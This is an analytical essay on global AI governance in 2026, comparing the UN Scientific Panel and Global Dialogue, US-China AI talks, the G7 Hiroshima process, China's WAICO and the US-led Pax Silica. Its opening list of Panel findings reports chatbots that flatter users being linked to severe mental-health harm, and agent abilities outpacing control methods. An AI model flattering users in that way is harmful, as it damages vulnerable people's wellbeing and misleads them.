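- The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lag behind.
- There are documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.
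- The AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, which depends on infrastructure, skills and public institutions as well as on access.

The Panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and operating at company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

These findings support both sides of the argument over priorities. The computing figures leave about a tenth for all other countries combined, which supports the Group of 77's case for capacity-building. The finding about agents supports those who put safety first. Bengio and Ressa declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's evidence. This may protect the Panel, but it also leaves each government free to quote only the findings that suit it.

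Doubts about the Panel's independence began before it had written anything. Besides Ukraine's complaint about a conflict of interest, Britain urged the members at their appointment to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", a request about the Panel's conclusions as much as its methods. After the preliminary report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the title of a Tech Policy Press critique that the report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had herself served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

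The experts serve in a personal capacity, for fixed terms that run until February 2029. It was also harder for one government to strike out a name because Guterres recommended the whole list and the Assembly appointed it. But governments can still put forward candidates, and in February they showed that they care who is appointed. A finding that both Washington and Beijing disliked would be better evidence of the Panel's independence than its rules. The figures on computing power don't quite provide that evidence, since China can use them against the United States and the Trump administration is proud of the American lead.

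### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It was the first meeting devoted to AI governance in which all UN members could take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* promised that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table of AI", though every country had also had a seat when the General Assembly negotiated its resolutions in 2024.

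The United States, which had not attended the launch, took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The level of a delegation is an imperfect signal, since a European Commission official, Roberto Viola, also delivered the EU's statement. But the American choice fits the administration's earlier position. It had called the Dialogue an overreach five months before, and sending an adviser let it state its view without lending the meeting a minister's prestige.

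Over the previous six months the organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Dialogue should cover. Governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues note that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

One explanation is that governments are responsible for their countries' development, while researchers and campaigners often specialise in risk. Another is that most governments represent developing countries, so a ranking that counts all governments equally will tend to reflect those countries' needs. The contributors chose to take part, so the result is not a representative survey of world opinion. Still, in a forum where each government has one vote, safety starts as a lower priority than computing power and skills. That favours any sponsor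 who emphasises development, as China does.

The meeting produced no binding rules. Its main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives so that, for example, countries could use the same terms and report AI incidents in compatible ways. Costa Rica suggested reaching a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks this could spare smaller countries from choosing between incompatible American, Chinese and European systems, but says it cannot constrain the United States or China. CSIS had argued in September 2025 that governance without the leading holder of the technology was unlikely to mean much in the near term.

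The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because its current mandate does not extend beyond its second session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, but could neglect it if less interested in it.

### Two readings of China's support

China has backed each of these steps, and analysts disagree about why. CSIS sees China's support as a bid for influence. If states develop standards by consensus, American companies and officials have less say over them than they would in a market that runs on American products. UN meetings also give Chinese diplomats a large audience for their complaints about export controls.

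The other reading is that China's stated interest in development is sincere. China also faces technological barriers and has good reason to want open access to chips, models and research. It has asked for much the same things in different forums since 2023. The Group of 77's demands have also been consistent: Iraq called for the full inclusion of developing countries in August 2025, and Uruguay called for their "fair inclusion" in February 2026.

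China's statement in Geneva can be read both ways. Its ambassador there, Jia Guide, said that digital sovereignty means countries may choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Many developing countries would agree, but a supplier would also say this if its main competitor were pressing customers to buy American. China has 15% of the computing power of the largest systems, far less than the United States, but it differs greatly from the rest of the Group of 77, most of whom would be its customers.

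There is little sign that China changed what other states wanted, which matters more for soft power. Poorer countries had their own reasons to ask for computing power and training, and Nye's rooster is a fair warning against crediting Beijing with their preferences. China may still have become more attractive by championing a cause that was already popular. Whether that appeal lasts should depend on what China delivers. If its help goes only to governments that vote with it, the first reading becomes much more convincing.

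### The "main channel" and the talks with Washington

In September 2026, China agreed to a bilateral AI channel with the United States, which sat awkwardly with its claim that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September. Officials from the two countries had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

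Xi's state visit to Washington ended the next day with an agreement to continue talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's terms: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Neither side said what kind of incident would be serious enough to report. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, while Chinese statements kept the ordinary term.

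A journalist asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether this marked a shift towards the American approach. Guo answered that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). These positions are compatible in principle, since a main channel need not be the only one. Rivals with nuclear weapons also have good reason to talk directly about accidents, because a warning sent through a body of 193 members would arrive too late.

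But the subjects expected in US-China talks differ from those China stresses at the UN, which are mainly capacity-building and fairness. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two governments to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command of them. The Seoul ministers had wanted common work on these questions, on which most countries have the least say. If China takes the control of the most powerful systems to Washington, the UN is its main channel for winning support and for development, but not for the risks that only the two leading powers can do much about. The United States similarly separates global regulation from bilateral cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety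 Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and that he met Xi the same day to discuss cooperation on AI.

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent, on his return, said the two presidents had agreed that humans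 should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account does not include that agreement, and neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

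## Groupings by invitation: the Hiroshima AI Process, China's new organization and Pax Silica

Some groupings fall between the 193-member General Assembly and a channel for two presidents, and their founders choose their partners. Natorski distinguishes multilateralism, which is inclusive and applies the same principles to everyone, from "minilateralism" and "coalitions of the willing". Founders can leave out the governments most likely to object, which helps a small group agree on the more demanding rules that Finnemore described. But outsiders had no say in the text and have little reason to accept it, so founders usually try to recruit more members afterwards. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the US-led Pax Silica have all done this, though they offer new members very different things.

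### Hiroshima: rules for companies

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the other G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Guiding principles and a code of conduct followed in October, each with eleven points for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test a model before release by attacking it to find weaknesses, monitor for misuse afterwards, publish what the model can and cannot do, protect it from theft and, where feasible, make AI-generated content identifiable. The code is more specific than anything the General Assembly has adopted on AI, but it lacks the Seoul commitments' provision that companies name a level of risk at which they would stop.

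The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a public questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, report on them, handle incidents, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and contribute to wider social goals. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and large Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NEC. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of its digital ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on more data sources, and its backers also want companies to adopt the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents.

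Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris in May 2024, with 49 countries and regions, to reach beyond the G7. Its members support the principles and code but take on few duties, because these apply to companies. Most of the first members already belonged to the OECD, so their support is only weak evidence that Japan changed anyone's mind.

Observers have seen the Hiroshima AI Process as a counterweight to China, to the UN or to the EU's binding law. The evidence for the China reading is the G7's language about democratic values and China's absence. But China is not a G7 member, and the leaders started the process five months before Xi announced his own initiative. They also started it before Guterres appointed his Advisory Body, which is evidence against the UN reading, and the G7 countries did not oppose either of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI.

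The evidence is better for the EU. In 2023 the European Parliament and member states were still negotiating the AI Act, while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary rules. The code gave other governments an international text they could cite without copying European law. But it was hardly an anti-European project, since the EU took part in the G7's work and the Commission welcomed the code as a complement to the Act. The code was probably a compromise among allies who disagreed about binding rules, and one that later efforts by China and the UN made more useful to them.

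### Évian, June 2026

A month after the update, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process. On AI, the leaders gave most attention to children, with commitments to build safety into products from the start, adapt chatbots to a user's age and act together against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders.

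The OECD can go on collecting reports without the leaders mentioning the process, but the omission suggests that they no longer wanted to show off the code. A more pressing question was who could use the best American models. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that the G7 discussed access for "trusted partners", and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules, to which Canada agreed.

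France had also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. Within a month, Kenya and Brazil had joined the Chinese organisation.

### WAICO: a treaty before a programme

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Shanghai was already the provisional choice for its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that no country formally announced it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

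The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds technology exchange, joint research and the reduction of inequalities. WAICO has the legal form of a treaty body, but so far its aims are closer to principles than to norms, because none of them specifies what a company or government must do with an AI system.

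Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said China had been the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The ministry's spokesman welcomed further members, so the invitation extends to almost every country.

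Reuters counted ten African countries among the founders, but participants in a Brookings dialogue a week after the signing said that few African countries had joined and that members were concentrated among large emerging economies. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) supports Reuters. It lists Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia as first-day signatories, which makes African countries over a third of the founders. Three of the eight later signatories were also African. The participants' claims that few of the signatories were high-level and that no Western country had joined are better supported. Nigeria and Egypt, two of Africa's largest economies, are also missing.

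Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The training offer is modest, at fewer than eight places per country each year if shared equally among the Group of 77's more than 130 members. Xi did not limit the places to WAICO's members, which makes them look less like a reward for joining.

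Computing power would be more useful to most members, but China is short of it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at the conference said Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. They also said that Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on American-designed chips through partners abroad.

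Graylin and colleagues give two interpretations of WAICO. The first is that China wants to set standards and make members dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO complements the UN, because its plans for training, data and computing closely match the AI fund Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intent and the second about the substance. Guterres seemed to favour the second. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

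The participants in the Brookings dialogue were less impressed, describing WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. That was fair in July, when it had a headquarters city but no programme of work. The programme will be better evidence than the founding agreement. Paying for computing that members can use with any supplier's models would support the complementary reading, while paying only for Chinese systems would support the competitive one.

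### Models that anyone can download

China's most attractive offer, its "open-weight" AI models, does not depend on WAICO. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the trained parameters of these models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how Chinese officials and executives promoted the models at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July. In a side room, they told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere how open models could help their economies. Pakistan, Russia and Zambia signed the WAICO agreement the following week.

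A government cannot easily use a freely downloadable model as a bribe, because it cannot withhold the model from countries that refuse to join WAICO. If a ministry in one of those countries chooses a Chinese model because it is cheap and adaptable, China gains influence more by attraction than by payment. The ministry can keep its copy if relations with China worsen, though it still depends on the developer for the next version.

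People can admire a model without admiring the state it comes from. Capelouto found that many officials distrusted Chinese models because the developers had not disclosed the training data and the models reflected Beijing's positions on sensitive subjects. One group of testers found that Chinese views on Taiwan's chip industry could appear in a DeepSeek-based assistant's answers about semiconductor policy. The analyst Samm Sacks replies that some of the models answer questions abroad that they would block in China, and that users can change the restrictions.

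Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads Tanzania's ICT commission, said that "America leads the pack" and China was "just catching up". He is developing a national model that local companies can build with either country's technology. Chinese firms built Tanzania's fibre network with Chinese state loans, and the country joined WAICO three days after his remarks appeared. Cameroon, a founding member of WAICO, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, has been willing to build on Chinese models.

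It is also unclear how far open models are a state strategy. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that the choice was commercial. Foreign demand has become their main source of growth, because customers at home pay little for text-based AI. In July, however, news reports said Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's most capable models. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. But if companies keep their best future models at home, China will have less to attract others with.

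### Pax Silica and the American stack

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, whose members sign a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. At its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten new partners joined: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. That brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

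Only Paraguay had voted with the United States against the UN's Scientific Panel four months earlier. The American approach to AI is evidently more popular than that vote suggested, though a government can support both growth and the Panel. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue's first session less than two weeks after her country joined Pax Silica.

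Pax Silica's funding is small so far. Tanner and colleagues report that on 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The funds come from the CHIPS Act, an American law that subsidises semiconductors. They would pay for a digital system to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals to speed them through customs. Panama's ports will test the system first, and other members may adopt it if it works. Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought Pax Silica had too little funding for its ambitions and complained that it had no public roadmap.

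The American AI Exports Program makes a more direct offer. It sells the "American AI stack", a package that runs from chips and data centres to models and applications. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists what buyers can expect:

- A new US Treasury fund at the World Bank, and financing from several American agencies, would help to pay for AI.
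- The "National Champions Initiative" would build a partner country's own leading AI companies into the package.
- A branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send technical staff to help put AI to work in public services.

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology, and he advised countries to aim for strategic autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. A buyer can keep sensitive data at home under this scheme but may still depend on Washington for new chips and access to models.

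Washington made that risk plain in June. The Next Web reported that the week before the Évian summit, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which cut off every foreign user. Capelouto describes massive disruption for companies and governments outside the United States. By late July, many Pax Silica signatories were asking for reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

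Even a brief loss of access to a model can convince a partner that it needs a second supplier. The State Department warns that Chinese offers begin with "initial promises of partnership that give way to dependency", but after June its own partners had the same worry about American offers. Xi took advantage of this worry in Shanghai by criticising "placing one country's security over that of others".

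### Attraction or inducement?

On paper, members of the three groupings receive quite different things.

| Grouping | Members | What they receive | What they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Friends Group | 49 countries and regions at its launch | A shared reference point and a link to the G7; no aid or technology | Support for principles and a code that apply to companies |
| WAICO | 38 by November 2026 | A seat in a new organisation; promised training and joint research, some of it open to non-members | A founding agreement with few specific duties |
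| Pax Silica | 24 by June 2026 | Supply-chain projects, and the hope of secure access to American technology | A non-binding declaration |

Public trust in the EU, the United States and China does not match their success in recruiting members, which counts against soft power as an explanation for membership. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries between January and April 2025, interviewing more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and a separate American sample. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Yet the EU has no comparable grouping of its own and has joined Washington's, while China set up the organisation with 38 members.

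The survey is only a rough guide to these memberships. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably raises its median. Only four of WAICO's original signatories were in the sample: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. The interviews took place before WAICO or Pax Silica existed and before the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Ministers who want data centres may also care little about whom their voters trust. Still, the figures make it hard to read WAICO's growth as a sign that the public in most countries admires Chinese regulation.

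The Hiroshima process comes closest to Nye's idea of attraction, because its supporters receive no money or technology for joining. But many of them already wanted voluntary rules before Japan proposed any. The process has also shown modest durability, since the G7 updated the reporting framework more than a year into Trump's second term, despite his administration's dislike of global governance.

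Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran have long been at odds with Washington and would have had reason to join almost any large AI body that excluded it, so China did not need to attract them. Ethiopia's government described its membership as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). It may have joined out of sincere agreement, hopes of Chinese investment, or both. Brazil and Kenya are more interesting because they had other options, since both were also invited to Évian. Joining WAICO required little of them and might benefit them later.

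More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024, nearly four times as many as have joined WAICO. Some may still be waiting to see what WAICO does, but the gap suggests that many governments like China's message about development without wanting to belong to a Chinese-led organisation.

Inducements are easier to see in Pax Silica. Panama joined in late June, and within a week the State Department advertised a project that would begin in Panama's ports. The Europeans' motive may be closer to fear, since they rely on American models and chips and have just seen how quickly Washington can withhold a model. The Netherlands has more leverage than most, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

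Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that he appreciated China's leadership and that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI. Kazakhstan seems to want American chips, Chinese models and good relations with both suppliers. If either side's view of how to govern AI had persuaded it, it would have had little reason to join the other's grouping so soon.
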